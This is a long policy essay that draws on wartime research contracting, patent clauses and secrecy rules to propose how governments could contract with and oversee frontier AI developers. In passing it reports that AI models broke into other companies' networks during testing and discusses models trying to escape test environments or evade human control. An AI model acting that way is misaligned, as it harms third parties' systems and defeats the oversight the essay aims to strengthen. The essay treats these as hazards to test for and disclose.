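This system allowed outside review. In 1941, physicists not deeply involved in fission research reviewed it. The reviewers expected useful results to take years but still backed the research. Lyman Briggs, who ran the uranium programme, then asked for three times as much money, and more than a dozen new contracts followed.

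Arthur Compton of the University of Chicago, the brother of NDRC's Karl Compton, chaired the review committee, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley was a member. By the end of 1941, both were directing major parts of the expanded programme. Their advice may have been entirely honest, and they were right that a bomb was feasible, but people who might lead a project have a reason to recommend it. For a safety review, a sponsor should at least bar reviewers from taking jobs that depend on a favourable report.

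NDRC's members had similar conflicts. Karl Compton of MIT supervised the division responsible for radar, and MIT received most of the radar money. Jewett of Bell Laboratories supervised communications and also headed the National Academy of Sciences. According to the National Academies' *The Postwar Organization of Science*, the Academy administered "huge sums" under contract with OSRD and issued subcontracts to universities and companies.

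Many of these awards were easy to defend on merit, and paying institutions at cost limited their financial gain. But a large laboratory also brought a university prestige, equipment and talented people. An AI agency that has to hire from AI companies can still require officials to stay out of decisions about their former employers, and let auditors without such ties review the awards afterwards.

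### Payment at cost

*Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a think-tank brief from IFP, describes OSRD's aim as "no profit, no loss", meaning that contractors should neither make money from war research nor have to subsidise it. Direct costs such as salaries and materials were fairly easy to repay. Indirect costs were harder because they covered buildings, heating and administration, which nobody can assign to a single project.

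OSRD paid a standard allowance for these costs, 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms, instead of measuring them for every contractor. Firms got more because OSRD expected them to pay taxes. According to IFP, the university percentage applied to salaries, not to the whole budget. A Congressional Research Service history, summarised in AIP (1994), describes the rate as "up to 50 percent of salaries and wages", so some universities may have received less. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, regard the allowances as generous and think OSRD meant them to make lending out top talent worthwhile.

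The table works through an invented project with $140,000 in direct costs. It applies the firm's 100 per cent to salaries as well.

| | University, mostly salaries | Firm, mostly salaries | University, mostly equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $100,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Materials and equipment | $40,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Indirect costs | $50,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Total payment | $190,000 | $240,000 | $150,000 |

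If the true indirect costs were $30,000 in each case, the first university would gain $20,000 and the second would lose $20,000, although OSRD meant both to break even. IFP confirms that the system overpaid some institutions and underpaid others. At a laboratory as large as MIT's, such errors could be very expensive. MIT kept the 50 per cent rate for its smaller contracts but negotiated ceilings on its overhead payments. Owens found that MIT and other large contractors settled the final amounts at the end of the war through separate overhead contracts.

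Paying overhead as a flat percentage of salaries would work badly for frontier AI, where pay and computing costs are very high. A company with a few highly paid researchers could collect a large allowance despite having very little overhead, while a university that powers and cools its own computers might not recover its costs. The Office of Naval Research began calculating a separate rate from each university's accounts in 1947, and an AI agency would probably have to do something similar from the start.

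Payment at cost has a modest advantage for safety. Under a fixed price, every extra test and every week of delay comes out of the contractor's margin. If the government repays the costs, managers have less reason to resist an inspector who asks for more time. The same is true of a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, because the fee does not shrink when the work takes longer. Critics complain that such contracts give nobody a reason to economise, but this matters less when the money is spent on precautions.

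Weapons manufacturers did make profits, sometimes very large ones, because nobody knew what a new device would cost until a factory had made thousands. In 1942 Congress used section 403 of an appropriations act to let the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission reopen contracts and recover excessive profits. By late September senators were holding hearings on that section, published as the Senate Committee on Finance's *Renegotiation of Contracts* (1942). Research that OSRD bought at cost left little profit to recover.

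The principle behind the 1942 law could also be useful for AI safety. When the government and a developer sign a contract, neither knows what dangerous abilities the finished model will have. A clause that let the government reopen the safety terms after testing would deal with that uncertainty much as the law dealt with uncertain costs. Developers would probably object that they could not plan around terms that might change, so the clause would have to specify which test results could trigger a renegotiation.

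### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI developers resemble OSRD contracts in that they pay leading companies to develop prototypes. But unlike OSRD, the Pentagon will use the tools itself as well as commissioning the work and judging the results, which is the combination Bush warned against.

The agreements may be worth more to the companies than their size suggests. Cioaca (2025), in *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*, studied how share prices moved when firms won government research contracts. On average, the market valued a contract at 19 times its potential revenue, because production orders often follow. At that rate, a $200 million agreement would be worth $3.8 billion. The average comes from listed companies, and most of the value went to large firms that could also do the manufacturing, so it may not apply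 to AI developers. But if it is roughly right, the Pentagon could get more for its money by making later orders depend on safety conditions. A threat to withhold those orders would be credible, since the department is already dropping Anthropic from classified work after a dispute over limits on military use.

Using later orders in this way would conflict with Bush's advice. Cioaca found that firms invest their own money in research to win production contracts, and that this effect has weakened as the government has separated research contracts from production contracts. Complete separation could therefore leave the government paying for more of the research itself. As a compromise, the same department could buy both research and products while another agency runs the safety tests.

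The agreements also cover some safety work. According to contract passages reprinted by the AI Now Institute, the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning they would predict the dangers their own future models might pose. The stated aim was to help the department avoid strategic surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

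The forecasts could still be worth buying, even though Khlaaf is right about the conflict. A developer usually knows what its next model can do months before anyone else, so a government that refused to ask would find out later. But treating the forecast as an assessment would be a mistake. OSRD's medical committee needed the drug companies to make penicillin, but it had hospitals report on whether the drug worked. The Pentagon could likewise pay developers to disclose what they expect and pay someone else to check it.

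### When the companies pay the government

Companies provide much of the support for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which aims to build a national AI platform for science. Wilkinson reports that $2.4 billion has been pledged to its consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $500 million from AMD, which both sell AI chips. OpenAI pledged $200 million, which equals the maximum value of its defence agreement. By comparison, one of the mission's own funding calls offered $293 million. That call required large teams to have a private partner. More companies took part in the first 278 team awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profit organisations.

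This may be a good bargain for taxpayers when it funds ordinary scientific research, but it would be a poor basis for safety oversight. The department can't threaten to stop paying a company that is giving it resources, and officials who rely on a company's credits may hesitate to publish bad test results about its models. The companies also gain if government scientists get used to their products. These problems can arise even if everyone acts in good faith. If the consortium takes on safety testing, Congress should pay for that part separately.

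Equity would give the government a different conflict of interest. OSRD took no shares in its contractors, so it lost nothing when a company's sales suffered. Sam Altman has suggested that the government take 5 per cent stakes. If a safety delay cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 2 per cent, the public fund holding such a stake would lose $1 billion on paper, and the officials responsible for the fund would have a reason to oppose the delay.

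A 5 per cent shareholder also has little control. Other shareholders can easily outvote it, and it has no general right to inspect a laboratory or halt a training run. The government could instead ask for a "golden share", a special share that carries a veto over particular decisions. That would give it the power to delay without a large financial stake. But if the veto belonged to the officials who wanted the company to beat China, they might never use it for safety. A stake may still be a sensible way to share AI profits with the public.

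### A federally funded AI laboratory

The arrangement most like the Radiation Laboratory would be a publicly funded AI laboratory run by a university or another contractor. It could hire people from several companies, own its equipment and test models without depending on any one developer. MIT's OSRD contracts came to about $1.8 billion in 2022 prices, or roughly $360 million a year over five years. That is 36 times the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. A budget of that size could support a large staff to test frontier models and study how to control them, but it would not pay for training many of them.

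Such a laboratory would still need a legal right of access to the companies' models, which public funding alone does not provide. If the Pentagon sponsored it, the laboratory would probably drift towards building military tools, as the Radiation Laboratory moved from research into engineering and production once its devices worked. An agency that neither buys nor promotes AI would be a safer sponsor, although it might have less influence with the President than Bush had.

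The laboratory's funding should also last longer than the contracts it examines. In July 1941, when Congress was late in passing its annual appropriations, MIT agreed to guarantee half a million dollars of salaries for key staff at the Radiation Laboratory, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally guaranteed another half million. Federal money soon arrived, and Rockefeller did not sell radar, so his guarantee posed no obvious conflict of interest. If an AI testing laboratory ran out of money, the organisations best able to rescue it at short notice would be the companies whose models it tests. Guaranteeing its funding for several years would remove that risk, while keeping the developers' contracts short would preserve the government's regular chances to refuse renewal.

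## Dividing rights in inventions, data and models

A government that pays for research must still settle who may use the results. In its first contracts, NDRC kept that decision for itself, and several companies refused to sign. After long negotiations, it wrote a second patent clause, which left most inventions with the contractor. The second clause had five paragraphs, so officials called it the long form and the original the short form. OSRD used both for the rest of the war.

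### One invention under two clauses

The Army's history of its atomic patents, Manhattan District (1946), reprints both clauses. Under the short form, a contractor had to give the government's contracting officer complete information about any patentable invention from the work. The officer alone decided whether to apply for a patent, who would own it and who could use it. The contractor accepted these decisions as final and promised that its employees would sign the necessary papers.

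Under the long form, the contractor disclosed every invention before the final settlement and chose which ones to patent. It owned those patents, and the government received a free and permanent licence to use the inventions for military, naval and national defence purposes. If the contractor did not want to file, the government could file at its own expense and take title, leaving the contractor with a non-exclusive licence. The government also got an option to buy licences, at a reasonable royalty, under patents the contractor already held on the same subject.

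Suppose that an engineer at a radio company, working on an NDRC contract, invents a receiver that would improve both bombers and household radios.

| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports the receiver | The company | The company |
| Who decides whether to file | The contracting officer | The company, but the government may file if it declines |
| Who owns the patent | Whoever the officer chooses, usually the government | The company, if it files |
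| Use in bombers | Free, if the government takes title | Free, under the defence licence |
| Use in the company's household radios | Only if the officer grants the right | Yes |
| Use in a rival's household radios | Yes, if the government licenses the rival | Only with the company's permission |

The last two rows explain most of the companies' resistance. According to Stewart, whom Gross and Sampat quote, many firms had spent years building know-how in the same field, and some government projects needed only small changes to the firms' existing inventions. Under the short form, NDRC could take an invention that a firm might have made anyway, license it to the firm's competitors and refuse a licence to the firm itself.

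By adopting the long form, NDRC gave up title and the power to decide who else could use an invention. It also asked for a licence covering all government uses and failed to get one, so a civilian agency had no free right to the receiver. The agency could still have used it, but the government might have had to pay. Chappell and Kenyon explain in *Patent Costs of Military Procurement in Wartime* that Congress had changed the law in 1918 so that a patent owner could no longer stop a government supplier and could only claim compensation from the government.

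### Who ended up with the patents

OSRD kept the short form where it supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. Such contracts covered radar at MIT, rockets at Caltech and submarine detection at Columbia. OSRD also used the short form in medical contracts, which caused little argument because many medical researchers disapproved of patents.

Kreeger, in *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research*, reports that the government took full title to inventions in about a third of OSRD's contracts, which accounted for two-thirds of its spending. Nearly all the industrial contracts left title with the company. The armed services took title even less often than OSRD, with the War Department doing so in only 37 of its wartime research contracts and the Navy apparently in none of about 2,350.

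Kreeger, who had edited a 1947 Justice Department report that recommended public ownership, argued that companies would have accepted it if every agency had insisted. He pointed out that OSRD paid the same overhead rates whichever side got the patents. But nearly every firm got the clause it wanted, so those rates do not show what firms would have charged to give up title.

His better evidence comes from the Army's Quartermaster Corps, which asked for title for about six months and got it in about half its contracts, even though other agencies offered firms better terms. A government letter in the NSA's archives objected to a mandatory clause of this kind and expressed doubt that suppliers would accept it at all. The Quartermaster Corps' experience suggests that this view was too pessimistic, but that many firms would have refused.

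### Controlling the bomb through patents

NDRC's early fission contracts used the long form. In 1942 Roosevelt told Bush to arrange "as far as possible" for the government to own the patents from the project. Kreeger dates the order to late spring, the Manhattan District to the summer. Officials then converted the long-form contracts to the short form, retroactively to each contract's start date. Nearly all the contractors agreed, and some handed over inventions for which they had already filed patent applications.

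Patents are normally public, but secrecy orders kept almost all of these applications unpublished. WVIA (2008) reports that officials worried that scientists who owned patents might try to control how others used their inventions, and that an outsider might patent something first. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the broadcaster that the government wanted "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". His article *Patenting the bomb* describes the system as an ad hoc attempt at legal control.

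Under the Army's standard terms, the government always took title to inventions and had exclusive rights within the atomic field, but contractors could keep rights outside it, depending on their work. A pure research contractor had no guaranteed rights. A firm that combined production with research kept at least a non-exclusive licence, and a firm that mainly adapted its own products kept the sole licence. A company that improved its pumps for a uranium plant could therefore keep rivals from selling the improved pumps to oil refineries.

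Two large companies, General Electric and Du Pont, got special terms. General Electric insisted on keeping title to inventions that were not important to the project. It later accepted the standard clauses for most work, but by then some Army engineers had copied its clause into other firms' contracts, believing it was standard, and officials had to renegotiate those contracts. For the Hanford plant, Du Pont insisted on having no patent rights and no responsibility for reporting inventions. A government that cares about safety should be wary of letting an AI developer give up patent rights in exchange for not having to report inventions, because reports are more useful to an overseer than patents.

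By the end of 1946 the Army's Patent Division was administering 2,424 contracts, of which 1,034 were subcontracts. It had recorded about 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 for patent applications. The Army got contractors to report inventions by withholding the final payment until they certified that a qualified person had searched their laboratory notebooks and reports for undisclosed ones. The division counted 6,305 notebooks examined. An AI contract could likewise withhold the final payment until the developer certifies that it has searched its test records and reported every dangerous result.

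The clauses worked less well for inventions that predated the contracts. Enrico Fermi held rights in a patent on slowing neutrons, a basic process in producing atomic energy, and *Slow Neutrons* describes his dispute with officials over royalties for the patent's use during and after the war. This problem would be much greater in AI, because a developer usually comes to the government with a model it has already trained.

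Kreeger treats the renegotiation as evidence that companies will give up patents when the government insists. It is weak evidence that frontier AI developers would do the same, because the atomic contractors were working at public expense on a product they could not sell, while a frontier developer would be giving up the product that funds its business.

### Unpaid contracts for penicillin

The unfunded token contracts for synthetic penicillin are closer to the AI case because several of the firms were already doing their own research. The Committee on Medical Research brought together nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture, and passed information between researchers while trying not to expose data that a company might consider proprietary.

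British officials wanted a similar clearing house. Correspondence described in Wellcome Collection's *MRC/IC(P)/TRC Collaboration* (1943) contains a proposal that Merck and Squibb in America and the Therapeutic Research Corporation in Britain stop exchanging findings on synthesis privately. They would instead send all such findings to Britain's Medical Research Council, which would share them only with chemists who had agreed to the scheme.

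The British and American teams shared too little. The companies making natural penicillin had little to gain from patents on the drug itself, because the molecule was already known, but their production methods were valuable. Albert Elder, who coordinated production, thought one firm's improvement might quickly meet the whole need if every plant adopted it. According to Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021), the larger companies were reportedly reluctant to share everything they knew.

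### What American contracts now provide

Current American patent rules resemble the long form. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, and a 1983 presidential memorandum that extended its approach to large companies, a contractor reports the inventions it makes with federal money and can normally keep title. The government gets a free licence for any federal use, which NDRC failed to obtain. An agency can also make the owner license other companies in a few situations, including an unmet health or safety need, but no agency used that power in the law's first forty years.

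Separate rules for data and software matter more for AI. At the Pentagon, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for the development:

- If the government paid for all of it, officials can use the material and share it with anyone.
- If both sides paid, officials can normally share it only for government purposes during the first five years. They could give a safety tool to another contractor working for the Pentagon, but probably not to a rival developer for use in its commercial chatbot.
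- If the company paid for all of it, officials mostly have to keep the material inside the government.

For commercial software, the government usually accepts the licence that other customers get. The categories of software and technical data predate large AI models, and a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) do not fit neatly into either definition. A drafter should therefore name the weights in the contract rather than rely on a court to classify them later.

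Some agreements are not covered by these rules. The Pentagon can buy prototypes through "other transactions", which are exempt from the Bayh-Dole Act, and it used one for its 2025 agreement with OpenAI. The two sides can then negotiate almost any division of rights. Officials who know what they want for safety can use this freedom to seek it, but a developer with strong bargaining power can use it to give them less than the standard terms would.

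The government's own data needs protection as well. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Separate clauses cover how agencies may use the models they buy.

### What title does not settle

A government that owns the patent on a new training method and has unlimited rights in the resulting model may still be unable to test that model. The weights may be on the company's servers, and a right to use them does not oblige the company to deliver a copy unless the contract requires it. Officials who get a copy still need suitable chips and software to run it. They may also need the company's engineers to explain why the model behaves differently when it has access to certain tools.

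Penicillin makers faced the same gap between legal rights and know-how. A government can narrow it by asking for working access and a set number of hours of technical help, neither of which requires ownership.

Government ownership of the weights could even make safety worse, because every additional copy is another target for thieves and an agency that owns a valuable model has a reason to play down its defects. The short form would be particularly risky for test results, because it would let one contracting officer decide whether other developers heard about a hazard. An officer working for a military customer might consider secrecy safer even when several companies had the same problem.

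Developers have a good case for keeping title to their models. They have usually paid for the training themselves, and a government contract may add only a small adaptation, as some NDRC contracts did. If an agency could license the model to competitors, investors would be less willing to fund the next one. Companies also protect many training methods as trade secrets, which lose their value once a rival learns them.

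This argument is weaker for test results. A company can earn a return on training a model even if others know how it fails. It may fear that publishing the results would embarrass it or help attackers, but delaying publication to allow repairs and removing dangerous details would address much of that. The table shows how a contract could separate these interests.

| | Developer's case for control | What an overseer needs |
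|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Strong where the company paid for training | Access for testing, including to versions without safeguards |
| Training methods | Strong for trade secrets | Enough explanation to interpret the tests |
| Evaluation results | Weak, especially where the government paid | Permission to share them with other developers |
| Safety techniques | Depends on who paid | A right to license them to other developers |

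### Rights to test and to share

The right to test a model should apply no matter who owns it, and it should begin before release. A clause that covers only inventions "made under the contract" would not cover a model that the company trained earlier with its own money, just as OSRD's clauses did not cover Fermi's patent. A developer that does not need the contract may refuse to allow testing, but an agency about to rely on a model for important work has good reason not to buy from a seller that will not let anyone test it.

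The contract has to give government testers explicit permission to share findings, because federal employees can commit a crime by disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Otherwise, a cautious tester who finds that a safeguard fails may tell only the company that built it, even if its competitors use nearly the same safeguard. The contract could let the tester describe the failure to other developers after a short period for repairs, while keeping the model's weights and training methods confidential.

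Rights in safety techniques are harder to divide because some of these techniques also make models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, came partly out of safety research and then helped make commercial chatbots useful. A developer could reasonably refuse to give away a similar technique whose development it had funded. Where the government pays, it can follow the Rubber Reserve Company, a wartime federal agency that financed synthetic rubber research. Kreeger describes how the agency reserved the power to open the resulting inventions to the whole industry on equal terms. The Interior Department used a milder version for joint research, letting commercial partners keep their patents if they licensed all applicants at a reasonable royalty.

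The division of rights also needs to cover inventions by people who move between organisations. If a publicly funded AI laboratory borrowed engineers from several developers, each developer might claim what its own engineers invented there. The Manhattan District avoided this by applying the borrowing organisation's patent terms to loaned workers.

For models the government does not finance, a version of the penicillin token contract may be the most realistic option. Developers could agree, without payment, to send safety findings to a testing body, which would pass them on to the other members. The agreement should list the minimum each company must send, such as results from tests for cyberattack ability and attempts to evade human control, because a general promise to cooperate would let each company withhold whatever was most useful to its rivals. The testing body should also warn developers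 outside the scheme about serious hazards, since a company that declines to join can still release a dangerous model.

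## Setting secrecy rules that still let hazards be known

A contract that commits a developer to sharing its safety findings may also contain a secrecy clause that prevents it from doing so. Wartime contracts put many thousands of people under secrecy rules. The rules were meant to guard against real enemies, but they also covered facts that workers and engineers needed to stay safe.

### Clearances and compartments

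OSRD's contractors could use only cleared people on secret work, meaning people whose backgrounds the Army or Navy had checked. Under compartmentalization, even cleared workers got only the information they needed for their own tasks, so one spy or careless talker could not give away a whole weapon.

The same principle limited what OSRD's divisions could share with each other. From December 1942 its weapons arm had 18 divisions, plus special sections for fission and the proximity fuze. Gross and Sampat describe the divisions as fairly independent. Bush could see the whole programme, but a chemist working on explosives had no general right to read about radar.

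General Groves regarded compartmentalization as the heart of the bomb project's security and wanted it even among senior physicists. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on a regular colloquium where scientists could discuss the whole problem.

Some of the contracts were secret too. Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985), a study for the Energy Department, reprints an article from the University of Chicago's subcontracts. The subcontractor accepted all the conditions of the university's contract with the Army, and in the same article acknowledged that nobody had shown it those conditions. It did get some protection from hidden bills, because it owed no money, property or services beyond what its own subcontract specified. (The terms it could not see included an indemnity in its favour.)

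### Uranium in ordinary machine shops

The reactors at Hanford and Oak Ridge were fuelled with slugs, small pieces of uranium metal machined to an exact size. Du Pont managed the supply and looked for commercial firms with the right machines and spare workers. On 31 March 1943 a company in Columbus, Ohio, pressed the first uranium billets into rods, and other firms rolled, straightened, machined and ground the metal. About 14 of the roughly 40 companies known to have joined the slug programme handled uranium itself.

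Uranium dust can damage the kidneys, and fine turnings can catch fire. Aerospace Corporation found that, to comply with security requirements, the buyers placed orders before they could disclose the hazards, and sometimes never discussed them with the firm that took the order. At least one order called the uranium "special metal", and others mentioned only metal rods or tubes. In a letter of 22 April 1943, an official in Chicago reported that a shop would start machining that morning. He wrote that nobody was revealing classified information to the firm, although it would be working with classified material. He expected the job to last no more than a week and wanted it to attract as little attention as possible.

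The project made up for some of this by having the Metallurgical Laboratory's medical staff study the hazards, visit the shops, sample the air for metal, watch the work and review workers' physical examinations. The medical staff then advised the plant's managers and government representatives on what to change, and Du Pont had to make sure the changes were made. Project staff also seem to have been present whenever a firm worked the metal, often at weekends, when the rest of the factory was closed.

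This arrangement could protect a machinist quite well without telling him much. A doctor who finds too much metal in the air can demand better ventilation without mentioning a reactor. But the owners depended entirely on Du Pont and the laboratory and had no way to check their advice. Du Pont's medical division kept all the health records. After the visitors left, an owner who did not know what the metal was could hardly judge whether the dust in the building mattered. In 1985 the Energy Department was still working out whether it had authority to clean up such sites.

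That question may have biased the evidence. Aerospace was arguing for federal responsibility, and the owners' ignorance was one of its main grounds. Its description of the medical visits relies partly on a history that Du Pont wrote. According to the study, there was also a general lack of knowledge about uranium's hazards at the time, so secrecy was not the only cause of the owners' ignorance. The April 1943 letter is better evidence, because its writer had no reason to exaggerate how little the shop knew.

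The firms that supply a secret AI project are in a similar position to the machine shops. A company that rents out computers for testing a model does not need to know how the developer trained it, but does need to know if the model has tried to break out of its test environment, because an escape could next affect the company's own network and its other customers.

### The danger of a chain reaction at Oak Ridge

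A simple warning about dust would have helped a great deal in the uranium shops. Staff at the Army's plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the kind of uranium used in a bomb, did not know some of the physics.

Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later said that army officers at the plant knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and planned never to have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons down and that slow neutrons split uranium far more readily, so a much smaller quantity dissolved in water can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, even without a nuclear explosion. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, noticed the danger on a visit when he saw how workers handled the solutions.

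Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain them. If the officers objected to telling the plant's engineers how neutrons behaved, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. By Feynman's account, the officers agreed within minutes, and the engineers redesigned parts of the process.

Feynman told this story decades later and was near the centre of it, so the dialogue and timing may be unreliable. But the hazard was real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution ran into a drum at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant and started a chain reaction, exposing eight workers to radiation.

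The officers at Oak Ridge were following a safety rule, so the problem did not require negligence. The rule rested on a false assumption that only people in another compartment could have corrected, and the officers did not know enough to ask the right question. A secrecy rule that releases hazard information only on request would therefore have failed. The warning came only because a physicist from the other compartment happened to visit.

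### Secrecy to avoid lawsuits

After the war, officials began to use secrecy to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits, as well as to keep information from enemies. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the Army's atomic programme in January 1947. In 1995 President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments published memoranda from the commission's first year. Under one, from April 1947, officials were to keep secret any document on human experiments that might turn public opinion against the programme or lead to lawsuits. Officials also consulted the commission's insurance staff about what to release, and drew up guidance for rewording or deleting passages that might encourage claims.

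These memoranda are unusually strong evidence because the officials wrote down their motive at the time and did not expect outsiders to read it. They also show the risk of letting an interested party apply a secrecy rule, since the commission that decided what was secret also ran the plants and would have faced the claims. The secrecy did nothing for national security, and it deprived people of information that might have helped them connect an illness with their work.

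### What patent secrecy cost

The cases above show that secrecy hid dangers, but not how much wider harm it did. The best measurements come from patents. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office withhold a patent for as long as necessary and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Breaking an order could eventually bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and there was no appeal.

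Secrecy orders on patent applications were much easier to impose than to lift. Patent examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from four agencies, including OSRD. If any one agency recommended secrecy, the Patent Office issued an order. It lifted an order only if all four agreed, which could take up to six months. OSRD's records contain 4,837 orders and note only 311 early releases. One reviewer said he considered whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the enemy could use the information. Neither test covered whether someone might need the information to stay safe.

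*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses these records to estimate how secrecy affected later invention. The government issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications filed during the war. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that at the peak, more than half of the patents in fields such as radar and synthetic materials became secret, and in some cases 90 per cent.

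Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. Gross addressed this by using differences in how long inventions stayed secret. The Patent Office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in July 1940 could have been secret for more than five years, and one filed in June 1945 for only about five months. He compared secret patents with open ones from the same year and technical class, then examined how the gap changed between the early and late years of the war. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after November 1945.

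Gross measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited the earlier one. Among inventors without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than secret patents filed in 1940. Applications that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, and neither did firms' citations of their own earlier work, which suggests that secrecy itself caused the difference. The loss of citations appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so Gross thinks secrecy delayed a generation of inventions but did not permanently suppress the ideas.

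Firms with a high share of secret patent applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms with no OSRD contract. Patent data cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or just stopped filing, though Gross leans towards the first explanation because larger firms would have been better placed than small ones to switch to trade secrets.

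To measure commercial use, he searched five of du Pont's product catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949. This is consistent with secrecy keeping products off the market, but it is evidence from one firm in one industry, and other companies may have sold substitutes.

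Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to inventions by OSRD's own contractors, which may be the most useful result for a drafter. This may be because contractors could ask for permission to disclose secret inventions to others, especially military suppliers, although having a government customer could also explain it. If sharing was the reason, letting cleared organisations talk to one another may avoid much of the damage from secrecy. For AI, this would favour letting several developers and testers see a secret safety technique over confining it to the company that invented it.

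### What secrecy protected

Secrecy also seems to have served its main purpose, keeping a large body of technology out of public view for years. Gross tracked new technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Other patents and books used these words no more often than words from open patents until 1945, when their use jumped. Other security measures were in force at the same time, so the result cannot be credited to patent orders alone. A word's absence from books also doesn't prove that no spy had learned it.

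Keeping a device out of enemy hands could be worth a great deal in a war. For most of the fighting, Allied commanders used the proximity fuze only where the Germans could not pick up an unexploded one and copy it. The argument for guarding a frontier model's weights is even stronger, since nobody can take back a stolen copy and most testers can work on the developer's own computers.

Outside evaluators can also leak secrets. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests frontier models, disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May others probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive information, but it called both near-misses and spent more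 on security. A developer has fair grounds to insist that evaluators meet a security standard before they see its secrets, but much weaker grounds to refuse evaluation altogether because of the risk of a leak.

Information about a hazard can itself be dangerous. A full description of how to get a model to explain bioweapon production would warn other developers but also help a terrorist. This problem did not really arise with the radiation papers or the uranium shops, because knowing that a dust is poisonous does not help anyone build a bomb.

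### The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster improvement matters for safety because it leaves a company less time to understand each model before the next arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

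Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The report therefore opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

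Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason that goes beyond profit, because if the missing pages explained which methods had doubled the pace, publishing them might have spread the problem METR was there to measure.

Readers had to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence showed. That was hard to accept because much of the evidence had several sensible readings, according to METR, and its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Her point is strongest for new hazards. People accept a pressure test on a boiler without seeing the engineer's notes because engineers agree on how to test boilers, but researchers have no settled way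 to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

Anthropic's secrecy in an earlier document is harder to defend. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Publishing that uncertainty would have alerted the public that the company might already have passed an important mark, while giving competitors almost no help in training a model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed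 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

British legislators then asked for the full assessment. White (2026), in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026). He conceded that there was a case against publication, but argued that the committee could still be given a copy in confidence, and asked for one by 11 December. Byrne was right to separate publication from confidential disclosure, because Anthropic's stated reason is about rivals and would justify withholding the material from the committee only if the committee was likely to leak it.

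### A rule for separating hazards from designs

A contract could define hazard information as whatever people need to know to avoid harm or judge how likely it is. The project would have to give this information, unprompted, to everyone exposed to the hazard, in the least revealing form that still let them protect themselves. If no such form existed, it would have to give the full details to a security-cleared person outside its management who had the power to act. The project could never withhold hazard information to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits or lost sales, but it could keep everything else about the design secret.

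The table applies this rule to the wartime cases and to three from AI.

| Case | Hazard information | Design secret | What the rule would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium shops | The dust is poisonous and the turnings can burn | What the metal is for | A warning before the firm accepts the order |
| Oak Ridge | Water sharply lowers the safe quantity | How the bomb works | Clearing the plant's engineers to learn the relevant physics |
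| Radiation papers | Exposures and their effects on health | Details of weapons or production | Release with any weapons details removed |
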